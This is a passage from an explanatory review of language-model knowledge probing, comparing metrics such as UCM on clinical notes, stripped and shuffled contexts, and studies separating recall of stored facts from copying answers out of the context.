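| ClinicalBERT | 26.4 | 81.2 | 30.2 / 53.3 / 16.5 | 37.0 / 56.0 / 6.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 21.8 | 87.2 | 28.7 / 49.5 / 21.7 | 23.0 / 67.0 / 9.9 |
| RoBERTa-base-PM | 28.1 | 90.2 | 29.8 / 42.7 / 27.4 | 30.1 / 58.3 / 11.5 |
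| RoBERTa-base-PM-M3 | 27.3 | 90.4 | 29.9 / 43.2 / 26.7 | 33.5 / 55.0 / 11.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 22.9 | 86.5 | 30.4 / 50.9 / 18.6 | 32.5 / 61.4 / 6.1 |
| RoBERTa-large-PM-M3 | 31.0 | 91.5 | 31.2 / 43.2 / 25.5 | 34.6 / 55.6 / 9.7 |
| BlueBERT-base-PM | – | – | – | 38.3 / 55.4 / 6.2 |
| BlueBERT-base-PM-M3 | – | – | – | 40.7 / 55.9 / 3.3 |
| BlueBERT-large-PM-M3 | – | – | – | 38.8 / 50.4 / 10.8 |

Adding context raised accuracy for every model, often by a lot. First-place accuracy rose too, for example from 10.5% to 64.4% for RoBERTa-large-PM-M3. Every context contains the target, so these gains do not show that the models had stored the knowledge. Yao and colleagues also point out that top-five scores around 90% do not distinguish the biomedical models from one another.

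Some of the scores without context are strange. BERT-base had a correct answer in its top five for 57.0% of probes but in first place for only 0.4%, while the larger BERT scored 0.9% and 0%. BioBERT's top-five score of 63.9% is more than three times the best on BioLAMA, 18.51%, though the two tests used different sets of facts. Yao and colleagues take such oddities as proof that top-k accuracy is unreliable, but an error in the test or the table could also explain them. The no-context scores of three RoBERTa models also match the earlier study's exactly, two of them under different model names, so it is unclear whether the two accuracy columns cover the same facts.

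Yao and colleagues favour UCM because its results make more sense than those of top-k accuracy. They report that, under UCM, large models are always better and training on text similar to the test documents is decisive. They concede that neither finding is surprising, but count this in UCM's favour because top-k accuracy did not produce the same findings. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because they judge a measure of knowledge by whether its results match what they already expected. An independent check would compare UCM with another test of the same facts.

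The results also only partly match expectations. On the per-fact scores, the large model has a higher Understand score than the base model in all three available pairs. On the per-model scores, it has a higher one in only two of four pairs. BERT-large scores 19.9% and BERT-base 20.5%, a gap that may be too small to be meaningful. BlueBERT-large-PM-M3 also scores lower than its base version, 38.8% against 40.7%, and its Misunderstand score is more than three times as high.

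The claim about training text has mixed support. Yao and colleagues consider three RoBERTa models the fairest comparison, because each later model continues the training of the one before. From RoBERTa-base to PM to PM-M3, the per-model Understand score rises from 23.0% to 30.1% to 33.5%, as they predicted. The per-fact Understand score hardly changes, from 28.7% to 29.8% to 29.9%, while Misunderstand rises from 21.7% to 27.4% and then dips to 26.7%. On the per-fact scores, biomedical training mostly made the target move more often, and most of the extra movement was downwards.

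Yao and colleagues also report that on the outpatient notes, which no model had seen in training, the biomedical models had higher Understand scores and lower Confuse and Misunderstand scores than the general ones. This is better evidence for their claim, but they give no figures. They add that models trained on MIMIC-III notes did slightly better on the outpatient notes. In the earlier study, the same kind of training had made results worse, which the researchers attributed to the difference between emergency care and ordinary clinical notes.

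The two versions of UCM can give very different results for the same model. For RoBERTa-base-PM, the per-fact scores rise in 29.8% of cases and fall in 27.4%, about what random movement would produce. On the per-model scores, rises are more than twice as common as falls. The versions weight facts and relations differently, which could explain this, but the paper does not discuss the gap.

### Real, knowledge-only, sorted and random contexts compared

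The last finding the paper lists is that real and knowledge-only contexts "do not have much differences", knowledge-only and sorted contexts have no big differences, and the results for random contexts "are unstable". The paper includes no table, measure of spread or statistical test for these comparisons. It averages the published scores over the document collections and does not report them separately for each type of context.

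Readers therefore cannot tell how small the differences were. In the RoBERTa comparison, Yao and colleagues treated a set of scores that included a per-fact gain of 1.2 points as a sign of greater knowledge. The paper sets no threshold for "not much", so it is unclear whether they would have described a two-point change from deleting the prose that way. Failing to see a difference also does not prove that the contexts are equivalent.

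UCM would also tend to hide a difference. On the per-fact scores, between 43% and 79% of steps left the target's rank unchanged. Many of these targets may already have been at the top, or so far down that one more symptom made no difference, and in either case removing the prose would not change the label. Where the target did move, UCM would not reflect any change in how far it moved. If a correct symptom raised the target by ten places in the real note but by only one in the bare list, the prose would matter a great deal, yet both steps would count as Understand.

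Opposite effects on different facts can also cancel out in an average. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured this in current models by placing 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before benchmark questions. They asked each question repeatedly, with and without the extra text, and compared the accuracy. GPT-4.1's average on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, did not change, but its accuracy on individual questions rose or fell by an average of 4.3 points. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, it fell by 19.7 points. The researchers had subtracted an estimate of chance variation from both figures. Across the models tested, most of the change came from large shifts on a minority of questions.

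The newer GPT-5.5 was steadier. Its average moved by no more than 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks, though the worst-affected tenth of questions lost between 4.3 and 12.2 points. Yao and colleagues used other models and removed relevant text instead of adding nonsense, so such effects could be larger or smaller in their experiment. But they could easily have made the same calculation by averaging the absolute difference between each fact's real and knowledge-only results.

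Zhang and colleagues also warn that a low score can make a model look stable. GPT-4.1 answered only 3.8% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam correctly, so it had few correct answers that added text could make wrong. Confuse has a similar weakness at both ends of the ranking.

The sorting result deserves a little more confidence than the deletion result, because the knowledge-only and sorted contexts contain the same names at every step, so UCM counts the same steps in both. If the target's distance from the blank mattered greatly, some difference should have appeared. But sorting leaves some notes unchanged, and including them in the average would dilute any effect.

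The paper does not say whether "unstable" means that scores varied between shuffles of the same note, between models or between document collections. It also does not say how many shuffles the researchers made of each note. If they made only one, some of the variation would come from the random choice of shuffle, and averaging over several would reduce it.

The way UCM selects steps may add to the problem. In the random context, a correct symptom can appear second in one draw and last in another. Its effect on the target probably depends on which names came before it and how much further the target can rise. The random context therefore changes both the order of the names and the situations UCM scores. Since sorting had little effect, these changes in timing could be as important as position.

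Repeating the shuffle would show whether the instability is due to chance. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (2025) did this for a different kind of probe, which tries to detect the questions that a model cannot answer. Of the small changes it tested, shuffling the answer options disrupted the probes most, although it did not change the meaning of the question. The amount of disagreement was almost the same across three random seeds, so the result did not depend on one particular shuffle. Order can evidently affect measurements of knowledge, at least in multiple-choice questions, and the instability that Yao and colleagues saw may be more than noise.

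The comparison weakly supports the idea that a list of names was enough to produce most of the change in these models' rankings. It provides less evidence about stored knowledge, because a model could copy the target from any of the four contexts.

### Later tests on generative models

No later study appears to have applied UCM or the three synthetic contexts to generative models, which write their answers word by word. This gap matters because today's leading models are generative and far larger than BERT. However, several studies have examined related questions with better statistics.

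Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KScope*, come closest to the aim of UCM. They rewrote each question in 20 ways, collected 100 answers from the model and tested which answers were clearly more common than the others. The result is one of five labels:

- **Consistent correct:** one answer dominates, and it is right.
- **Conflicting correct:** several answers are about equally common, and one of them is right.
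- **Absent:** the model spreads its answers evenly over all the options or mostly gives invalid ones.
- **Conflicting wrong:** several answers are about equally common, and all are wrong.
- **Consistent wrong:** one answer dominates, and it is wrong.

These labels separate cases that UCM merges. A fact the model always gets right is consistent correct, and one it can only guess at is absent, whereas both could count as Confuse under UCM if the target stayed in place. The method also distinguishes cases that a single measure of uncertainty would not separate. A model that gives three answers 45%, 45% and 10% of the time is about as uncertain overall as one that gives them 60%, 20% and 20% of the time, but only the second gives one answer more often than any other.

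Xiao and colleagues applied the test to nine models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with and without a supporting passage. The passage increased the share of consistent correct answers for every model on all four datasets. This share was lower on the two medical datasets than on the two general ones, with or without the passage. In a few cases the passage increased guessing, such as for Qwen-2.5-3B on questions about medical research, probably because the passages were long. But the passages contained evidence for the right answer, so a model could improve just by reading them, and the study did not test passages reduced to names.

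A significance test would have helped show which differences between the contexts were real. *HealthContradict* used one when comparing the accuracy of biomedical generative models with and without a passage. A correct passage raised Meditron3-8B's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, to 91.1%, and Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B's by only 3.8 points. Both gains were statistically significant (p < 0.001), so even a small difference can be real.

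Research on shortening a model's input does use stripped passages. *Concept than Document* (2025) compares keyword lists with summaries and other compressed versions of a passage, using the next-word model OPT-1.3b among others. Keyword lists resemble knowledge-only contexts, but their purpose here is to save space while keeping answers accurate, not to separate stored knowledge from language ability.

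In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch (2026) removed text in stages to find out how much models rely on it. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its main goal. With the title and abstract, they were right 96% to 97% of the time. With the title alone, accuracy fell to between 79% and 88%. With only the DOI, the code that identifies a published article, accuracy was 67% for GPT-5.2 and 63% for the other two.

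Always answering "positive" would have scored 58.4%. GPT-5.2 did better than this baseline (95% confidence interval 61% to 73%), perhaps because it had stored information about the trials or had learned which journals favour positive results. For the other two models, the interval runs from 57% to 69% and includes the baseline. Windisch's experiment cannot show what prose contributes, because deleting the abstract removed both the trial's results and the sentences that reported them.

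## Is the model recalling a fact or copying it from the context?

Stripping a clinical note down to its entities removes the prose but leaves the answer in the input. In every version of the nasal polyp note, the words "discolored nasal discharge" come before the blank, so a model could score well just by repeating them. The bare lists may make copying easier because they bring those words closer to the blank. To separate recall from copying, researchers have to change the answer in the input, for instance by hiding it or replacing it with a wrong one.

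### Hiding the answer

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, hid it. They tested BERT-large on LAMA's 41 Wikidata relations, where it averaged 30.36% with no context. Adding the first paragraph that a search system found for each fact raised the average to 41.44%. They then split the probes according to whether that paragraph contained the answer:

| Paragraph | Share of probes | No context | With paragraph | Change |
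|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | 45.30% | 34.83% | 64.13% | +29.30 |
| Does not contain it | 54.70% | 25.37% | 23.26% | −2.11 |

In the 2020 experiments by Petroni and colleagues, all of the average gain came from retrieved paragraphs that contained the answer. Related paragraphs without the answer did slightly more harm than good overall, correcting BERT-large on 3.2% of the Wikidata probes and misleading it on 3.9%.

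Cao and colleagues call this answer leakage, meaning that the context either states the answer or lets the model infer it. To look for inference, they masked the answer in the paragraphs and ran the probes again. BERT-large scored 35.66%, so nearly half of the 11-point gain remained. Copying cannot explain the remaining gain, because the answer was no longer in the paragraphs.

The rest of a paragraph may reveal the answer even when the answer itself is masked. For example, a reader can infer "California" from a text about Steve Jobs that mentions Silicon Valley. In a test of this, BERT-large recovered the masked answer from the paragraph in 60.23% of the cases where the paragraph had contained it. Adding the masked paragraph to the probe raised accuracy from 39.58% to 60.82% where BERT-large had recovered the answer, but only from 28.84% to 35.83% where it had not.

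This split doesn't completely separate leakage from recall. A model might restore "California" because the text implies it, or because Steve Jobs's birthplace is already stored in its weights. Even without context, BERT-large scored about 11 points higher on the probes whose answers it could restore than on the rest, which suggests that stored facts (or good guesses) played some part.

The effect also varied a lot between models. RoBERTa-large scored 23.65% with no context, 31.44% with the full paragraphs and 24.44% with the masked ones, so masking removed about 90% of its gain. Five of the 12 models Yao and colleagues studied are RoBERTa models, and direct copying may matter more for these than the BERT-large result suggests.

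The baseline of 30.36% does not measure recall alone either. Cao and colleagues built a second dataset, WIKI-UNI, which has the same relations but makes every answer to a relation equally common. BERT-large's accuracy dropped to 16.47%. The model was largely repeating whatever each template suggested. On average, its five most frequent predictions for a relation made up 52.18% of its answers, although the five most frequent correct answers covered only 7.78% of the probes.

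### Right type, wrong entity

A context can also help without containing or implying the answer. Cao and colleagues placed ten example facts before each probe, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii" before "Steve Jobs was born in ___". None of the examples had the right answer as its object, but BERT-large's average score still rose from 30.36% to 36.23%. The examples changed 11.81% of the answers from wrong to right and 5.94% from right to wrong.

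The examples helped mostly by showing what kind of thing belongs in the blank. To measure this type guidance, the researchers gave each relation a type, the narrowest Wikidata category that covered more than 80% of its objects. For country of citizenship, the type is "sovereign state". When the examples were added, the share of answers that were sovereign states rose by 84.16 percentage points, and accuracy rose by 43.37 points.

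They then checked whether the examples also helped the model pick the right entity within the type, using the in-type rank, which is the answer's position among candidates of the same type. This rank improved for 33.05% of the probes, stayed the same for 35.47% and got worse for 31.47%, so the changes were close to random. The mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the in-type rank, rose only from 0.491 to 0.494.

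The same thing could easily happen with clinical notes. A knowledge-only context is a list of symptoms, which shows that the blank needs a symptom. All symptoms, including the target, may then rank above ordinary nouns, even if the model has stored nothing about nasal polyps. *Extracting Biomedical Factual Knowledge Using Pretrained Language Model and Electronic Health Record Context* deliberately did not restrict the answers to medical entities, so its rankings include this effect. Ranking the target only against other symptoms would remove it. Comparing correct with incorrect symptoms also helps, because both are the right type.

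### Four kinds of context

Hiding an answer reduces copying, but a wrong answer tests it more directly. Petroni and colleagues included both right and wrong answers in the four kinds of context they tried in 2020. BERT-large's averages were:

| Context | How the researchers made it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5% |
| Oracle | up to five sentences from the Wikipedia snippet that LAMA pairs with the fact | 63.6% |
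| Retrieved | first paragraph from a search system | 42.8% |
| Generated | five sentences that another language model wrote from the question | 29.0% |
| Adversarial | oracle context of another fact with the same relation but a different answer | 30.0% |

The adversarial context is the most useful one for telling recall from copying. For "Giacomo Tedesco plays in ___ position", it was a passage about baseball pitchers, which contains an answer of the right type that belongs to somebody else. A model that copied any suitable answer would do very badly, yet BERT-large lost only half a point.

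That looks like recall rather than copying, but the result depended on the layout of the input. The researchers had put a separator between the probe and the passage, as in BERT's training on pairs of texts. When they joined the two without a separator, adversarial contexts lowered BERT-large's accuracy by 12.4 points, a relative drop of about 40%.

They think this is because BERT was also trained to judge whether one text follows another. BERT's classifier for this task classified only 10% to 14% of the adversarial contexts as a match for the probe, compared with 89% to 99% of the other three kinds. RoBERTa, which was not trained on this task, was more easily misled. BERT may therefore have avoided the wrong answers because the passages were off topic, whether or not it had stored the correct answers.

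A generated context that is on topic but wrong can change a model's answer. For Tedesco, a footballer who played in midfield, the generated text described someone who "can play fullback, wing or centre", and BERT-large changed its answer from "center" to "fullback". Wrong passages can also mislead newer models. In *HealthContradict*, an incorrect passage on its own lowered the accuracy of Meditron3-8B, a biomedical model, from 82.4% to 60.8%.

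Clinical notes are more like the generated contexts than the adversarial ones, because they are about a patient with the disease in question. Yao and colleagues also put the note directly before the probe and do not mention a separator. Both features would tend to encourage copying.

### Passages rebuilt around a wrong answer

Yao and colleagues designed a control for this problem, the negative-target context. They go through the segments in order, starting at the target, until they reach the first incorrect object. They make this object the new centre, cut the passage again, and number the segments outwards from there. The original target is now just one of the correct objects.

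In the nasal polyp note, the first incorrect object is "sick feeling". The names then arrive in a different order:

| Step | Centred on the target | Centred on the negative target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | discolored nasal discharge | sick feeling |
| 2 | sick feeling | heartburn |
| 3 | postnasal drip | discolored nasal discharge |
| 4 | heartburn | hemoptysis |
| 5 | nasal stuffiness | postnasal drip |
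| 6 | hemoptysis | chest tightness |
| 7 | chest tightness | nasal stuffiness |
| 8 | chest pain | chest pain |
| 9 | wheeze | wheeze |
| 10 | shortness of breath | shortness of breath |

Unlike the adversarial passages, this control adds no new text. In the real context, the two complete inputs are identical after step 10. The two versions differ only in the order of the additions and the name whose rank the researchers track. The researchers built a negative-target counterpart for the real context and for each of the three synthetic ones.

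A model that only copies should treat any central name in much the same way, whereas one that has stored the facts should favour the discharge over the sick feeling. The table gives the UCM scores (the percentages of steps at which the central name rises, stays or falls). Each cell lists the target's score first and the negative target's second.

| Model | Understand (rises) | Confuse (stays) | Misunderstand (falls) |
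|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 20.5 → 2.6 | 73.0 → 92 | 6.0 → 4.9 |
| BERT-large | 19.9 → 2.6 | 75.0 → 90 | 4.5 → 4.7 |
| BioBERT | 32.0 → 10.3 | 58.4 → 72 | 9.5 → 17.5 |
| ClinicalBERT | 37.0 → 7.0 | 56.0 → 79 | 6.1 → 13.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 23.0 → 5.5 | 67.0 → 83 | 9.9 → 11.0 |
| RoBERTa-base-PM | 30.1 → 10.9 | 58.3 → 72 | 11.5 → 16.8 |
| RoBERTa-base-PM-M3 | 33.5 → 10.7 | 55.0 → 77 | 11.2 → 12.0 |
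| RoBERTa-large | 32.5 → 4.7 | 61.4 → 86 | 6.1 → 11.3 |
| RoBERTa-large-PM-M3 | 34.6 → 6.3 | 55.6 → 82 | 9.7 → 11.3 |
| BlueBERT-base-PM | 38.3 → 2.6 | 55.4 → 89 | 6.2 → 8.5 |
| BlueBERT-base-PM-M3 | 40.7 → 2.5 | 55.9 → 89 | 3.3 → 7.8 |
| BlueBERT-large-PM-M3 | 38.8 → 5.3 | 50.4 → 85 | 10.8 → 9.5 |

Yao and colleagues describe the two behaviours as "almost completely opposite" and conclude that the models understand these facts and do not just copy them.

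The scores don't fit that description well. If rises had turned into falls, Misunderstand should have gone up about as much as Understand went down. Averaged over the 12 models, Understand dropped by 25.8 points, from 31.7% to 5.9%. Confuse gained 22.9 of those points and Misunderstand only 2.8. For two models, Misunderstand went down. So in most cases, the wrong symptom stayed where it was when a correct one appeared.

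Their reading has some support in the steps where the central name did move. In all 12 models, the target rose more often than it fell and the negative target fell more often than it rose. But the negative target moved in only about 17% of the steps.

The rest is hard to interpret because Confuse does not measure where a name ranks. In the earlier study, the incorrect symptoms had average ranks between 19 and 23, close to the limit of 25. If the main study used the same limit, the models may have ranked many incorrect symptoms so low all along that they could not fall further. This would support Yao and colleagues' conclusion better than their own scores do.

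A more serious doubt is whether UCM counts the first step, where the central name usually rises simply because it has just entered the input. As written, the rule counts that step in the original context, because the target is a correct object, but not in the negative-target context, because the negative target is not a correct object.

This difference alone could produce a large gap. Suppose a note has four correct symptoms and a model only copies, so that the central name jumps up when it first appears and then stays put. In the original context, one of the four counted steps is a rise:

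$$U = \tfrac{1}{4} = 25\%, \qquad C = \tfrac{3}{4} = 75\%$$

In the negative-target context, the jump does not count, and the model scores 0% for Understand and 100% for Confuse. BERT-base's actual scores are not far from these, at 20.5% and 73.0% in the first case and 2.6% and 92% in the second.

The worked example by Yao and colleagues lists output rankings only from the first segment onwards, so they may have left out the first step. If so, the gap in Understand is decent evidence against pure copying, but if they counted that step, copying could explain much of the gap.

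### Links between symptoms

Even without the first step, the models could have been using links between symptoms that often occur together, instead of facts about the disease. Nasal discharge, postnasal drip and nasal stuffiness are linked in this way, but the sick feeling isn't linked to any of them. If so, adding postnasal drip should make the models predict nasal discharge as more likely and the sick feeling as roughly as likely as before. That fits the high Confuse scores quite well.

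The researchers' best evidence against copying comes from the earlier study, where newly added correct symptoms rose two to four times as far as incorrect ones. Both kinds had just appeared in the text, so a model that only copied should have raised them about equally. Symptoms already in the note also tended to move with new ones of the same kind, and the researchers concluded that the models sort symptoms into two groups using stored knowledge of the disease.

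This is good evidence against pure copying, but it doesn't rule out links between symptoms. When a new incorrect symptom was added, the incorrect symptoms already in the note rose too, which the researchers take as another sign of sorting. But if a model had stored the fact that neither heartburn nor nausea is a symptom of nasal polyps, there would be no reason for one to raise the other. A link between the two symptoms would easily explain the rise, since both are common in people with acid reflux.

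The negative-target contexts could help settle this. In the nasal polyp note, the discharge appears at step 3, after only the sick feeling and heartburn. If correct symptoms still rose further than incorrect ones here, the disease in the probe would be a more likely cause than links to the earlier names. Yao and colleagues do not report rank changes for newly added symptoms in these contexts.

### Passages that leave the answer out

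Another solution is to write a passage that leads to the fact without stating it, so the model has nothing to copy. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Liu, Xiong and Schütze, 2026) does this for 1,742 facts from nine relations. It tests nine Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, in five languages.

Each fact has a direct question, such as "Where is Germany's capital located?", and an indirect version. In the indirect version, a traveller arrives in Germany and heads to the country's political capital, and the model has to name the city. The researchers gave the traveller an invented name that did not occur in any of the large text collections they searched, so that the name would not suggest an answer. In a separate test, using real names instead made no consistent difference.

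Accuracy was generally lower for the indirect questions, but the size of the drop depended on the relation and the model. These are some of the English results:

| Relation | Model | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native language | Llama 3.2 1B | 93.8% | 79.2% |
| Native language | Llama 3.1 8B | 95.4% | 92.3% |
| Capital | Gemma 3 1B | 87.5% | 81.8% |
| Capital | Gemma 3 12B | 92.6% | 80.4% |
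| Continent | Llama 3.2 1B | 86.8% | 91.5% |
| Continent | Llama 3.1 8B | 93.4% | 93.4% |

Liu and colleagues found that scores usually fell less for larger models, although capitals were an exception for Gemma. The 12-billion-parameter version missed 43 of the 336 capitals in the indirect form after naming them correctly in the direct form. The model evidently had those facts in some form, so a lower score after adding context does not prove that a model lacks the fact.

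Some of these misses may not be failures of recall. An answer counted as correct only if the output began with exactly the expected name, and the story about a traveller allows a wider range of replies than the direct question does. Three solved examples before each question probably reduced this problem.

Removing the answer from the context also doesn't prevent guessing. A model can often guess a person's native language from their name, and official languages often resemble the names of their countries. The method rules out copying, but language ability could still explain some correct answers.

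### When memory and passage agree

Recall and copying are hardest to tell apart when the passage states a fact the model has already stored, because both then produce the same words. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) argues that no check of the output alone can distinguish them in this case.

A simple precaution is to ask the question without the passage first. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LASTINGBENCH*, did this with tests meant to measure how well models use long documents. Without the documents, GPT-4o still gave exactly the right answer to 41% of the questions in HotpotQA, one of the best-known tests. A correct answer with the document is therefore weak evidence that the model used it.

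Fang and colleagues also rewrote the questions so that the original answer was no longer right. Claude 3 Haiku still gave the old answer to 40% of the rewritten HotpotQA questions, and GPT-4o to 18%. The researchers attribute this to memorised answers, but the unchanged documents still contained the old answer, so the models could just as well have copied it.

Yu and colleagues compared the internal states of nine model versions with and without a passage. Half of the passages came from Wikipedia articles old enough to be in the training data, and half from articles that were too new. A classifier using the change in internal states separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Standard methods based on how well the model predicted the text reached 0.55 to 0.60.

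This shows that earlier exposure to a passage can leave a measurable trace. The researchers stress that it does not show the model used its memory for a given answer. The trace also disappeared on another benchmark, MIMIR, so part of the original result may come from differences between older and newer articles.

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, went further and tried to switch models between copying and recall. They wrote pairs of sentences that contained the same false answer. In one pair, the first sentence claimed that Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, is in the Americas, and the second mentioned the Americas in a remark about gardening. They averaged the difference between a model's internal states for the two kinds of sentence and used the result as a direction in which to push those states.

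On the question set PopQA, pushing Gemma 2 2B towards recall restored the true answer in up to 66% of cases where the model had been repeating a false claim. Pushing it towards copying made it copy a false name from a vague sentence in up to 34% of cases. Farahani and colleagues still conclude that copying is easier to induce, because it took a push only a tenth as strong and worked at several places in the input. The push towards recall worked only at the false name and made the output less fluent. The models had instructions to copy an answer from the context if they found one, which may have contributed to this difference.

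It would be simpler to ask the model where its answer came from. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied such reports in four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They started from 155 simple facts, kept those that each model could recall without help, and placed one of four kinds of one-sentence document before the question. The instructions told the models to prefer a relevant document to their own knowledge. For "What is the capital of France?", the usual pattern was:

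| Document | Example | Answer | Reported source |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | document |
| Counterfactual | The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | document |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | own knowledge |
| Neutral | a sentence about melting snow | Paris | own knowledge |

Between 92% and 100% of runs followed this pattern, except that OLMo-3-7B followed it in only 81% to 82% of runs with irrelevant documents, mostly because it refused to answer. The reports look sensible, but the first row is ambiguous because the models could already name Paris without the document. When a model reports "document" as its source, it may have used the document, or the report may only mean that the document contained the answer.

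To find out what the reports depend on, the researchers edited each model's cache, the stored results of its earlier processing, after it answered but before they asked about the source. Deleting the document from the cache or swapping it for another never changed a report, even though the models could quote the new document correctly. The reports were therefore not based on rereading the document.

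The researchers then took two runs with the same question and the same answer, "Paris", but different documents. They copied the part of the cache covering the question and answer from one run into the other. In all four models, every report changed to match the run the copied part came from. With longer Wikipedia paragraphs, 97.2% to 100% of reports changed this way. So the reports depend on something the model computes while answering.

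Pushing this part of the cache while the two smaller models were answering also changed their answers. When told to follow the document, OLMo-3-7B switched to its stored answer in 71% of cases and Qwen3-8B in 51%. When told to trust their own knowledge, they switched to the document's answer in 85% and 73% of cases, respectively.

These results do not measure how often the reports are right. Afendulev and colleagues edited only runs that had already given the expected answer and report, and they used a single wording of the question about the source. The results also do not show whether the trace in the cache records that the model used the document or only that the document offered an answer. All versions of the nasal polyp note contain the answer, so a model that reported "document" could still have recalled the symptom from its weights.

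## How much do word order and connecting words contribute?

Word order and connecting words, such as "the", "of" and "not", help a model predict ordinary text, though less than nouns and names do. In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) measured how much a passage of Wikipedia text helps a model predict the words after it. When they kept only the names and quantities, the passage helped 31% to 39% less. Yao and colleagues reported little difference when they stripped clinical notes in a similar way. Both results can be right because the tasks differ and a stripped note still contains the answer.

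### Usable information

O'Connor and Andreas measure usable information, an idea from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Usable information is what a given class of models can extract, whereas standard information theory also counts information that nobody can decode. In O'Connor and Andreas's example, a scrambled (hashed) password in principle narrows the real password down to a few candidates, but no known efficient program can recover them from the hash, so it is useless for predicting the password.

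The formal definition compares two models from the same class $\mathcal{V}$. Here $Y$ is the next word and $X$ is the context:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \inf_{p_1 \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_1(Y)\right] - \inf_{p_2 \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_2(Y \mid X)\right]$$

The model's loss, $-\log p$, is high when the model gave the actual word a low probability. The first term is the lowest average loss any model in the class can reach without the context, and the second is the lowest with it. The difference is the usable information. In practice, researchers train one model without the context and one with it, then subtract the second loss from the first.

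The result applies only to the chosen class of models. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that an input can contain a lot of information but little that a model can use, if the information is in a form too complex for that model. A stronger model might therefore extract more information from word order than the small models in this experiment did.

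To find out which parts of a context are useful, O'Connor and Andreas alter it and calculate the share of usable information that disappears. They call this share the ablated information. With $L$ for average loss, it is:

$$A = \frac{L_{\text{altered}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

The denominator is the benefit of adding the intact text, and the numerator is the part of that benefit lost when the text is altered. A value of 0 means the altered text is as useful as the original, and a value of 1 means it is no better than no extra text.

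For example, suppose that a model's average loss is 3.04 without the extra text, 3.00 with it and 3.01 with an altered version:

$$A = \frac{3.01 - 3.00}{3.04 - 3.00} = 25\%$$

These losses are invented, but their scale is realistic. A fall of 0.04 in loss lowers perplexity by about 4%, which is roughly what O'Connor and Andreas gained by lengthening the context from 256 to 768 tokens. Their percentages are shares of this small gain, so losing a quarter of it raises perplexity by only 1%.

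### Shuffling and deleting text from Wikipedia

O'Connor and Andreas used the architecture of GPT-2, an early next-word model, and trained their models from scratch on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million words. Each input began with 512 tokens of text that they altered, followed by up to 512 tokens of normal text. They trained a separate model for each alteration, as well as one with the first 512 tokens intact and one without them, and tested all the models on articles held back from training.

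They scored the predictions at two distances. The mid-range score covers the first 256 tokens after the altered text, and the long-range score covers the next 256. The table shows how much usable information each change removed:

| Change to the first 512 tokens | Mid-range | Long-range |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle three-word blocks across the whole text | 31% | 50% |
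| Shuffle three-word blocks within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffle the words inside each three-word block | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Substitute the preceding 512 tokens of the same document | 55% | 69% |
| Keep only named entities and quantities | 39% | 31% |

The percentages in the two columns are shares of different totals. Extra text probably helps more in the mid-range case, where the model has little other context, so the 84% lost at long range could be a smaller absolute amount than the 41% lost at mid-range.

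Word order mattered mostly among neighbouring words. Shuffling all the words, which broke up phrases as well as sentences, removed much more usable information than reordering whole sentences. At mid-range, even changes that could turn "man bites dog" into "dog bites man" removed only 14% to 16% of the usable information. The models may have made little use of who did what to whom, or such details may seldom affect the next word.

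Replacing nearer text with earlier text from the same document tests whether the context helps only by indicating the topic. The earlier text usually has the same topic, vocabulary and style, but the substitution removed more than half of the usable information at both distances, so the specific contents of the nearer text evidently mattered.

Deleting words often did less harm than shuffling them. At mid-range, keeping only nouns removed 20% of the usable information, and keeping nouns and verbs removed 13%. Keeping only function words, defined here as everything except nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, was much worse. The paper's abstract is too general in putting the loss below 15% both for keeping only nouns and for shuffling words within sentences, since the first removed 20% at mid-range and the second removed 55% at long range.

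At long range, keeping only the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) gave slightly better predictions than the full text. Deleting words can make the remaining information easier to use, even though it adds none, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains for altered inputs in general. O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the models had less to memorise when contexts were shorter. Their model's perplexity was about 11% worse on new text than on its training text, a sign of overfitting. When they filled the freed space with nouns and verbs from further back, usable information rose by 0.2% at mid-range but fell by 0.6% at long range, which fits this explanation.

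### Why stripped clinical notes could give a different result

The version with only named entities and quantities is closest to a knowledge-only context. It lost about a third of the usable information, while stripping the clinical notes changed little. Several differences between the experiments could explain the different results.

The most important difference between the two studies is what the models had to predict. O'Connor and Andreas scored every word of an article, including verbs, prepositions and punctuation, while Yao and colleagues scored only the ranking of medical names in a single blank. Prose could help a model a lot in predicting the next verb in an article but barely help it choose between heartburn and nasal discharge.

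The two studies also kept different words. O'Connor and Andreas used software that marks people, places, organisations, dates and quantities. Most symptoms, such as "wheeze", are ordinary nouns that such software would normally skip. A list of symptoms therefore resembles the nouns-only text, which lost 20%, but it is much narrower because it leaves out all other nouns.

The experiments also differed in how close the altered text was to the words being predicted. In the Wikipedia experiment, normal text usually separated the two. In the clinical experiment, the stripped list came directly before the probe, so it could have had a stronger effect in either direction.

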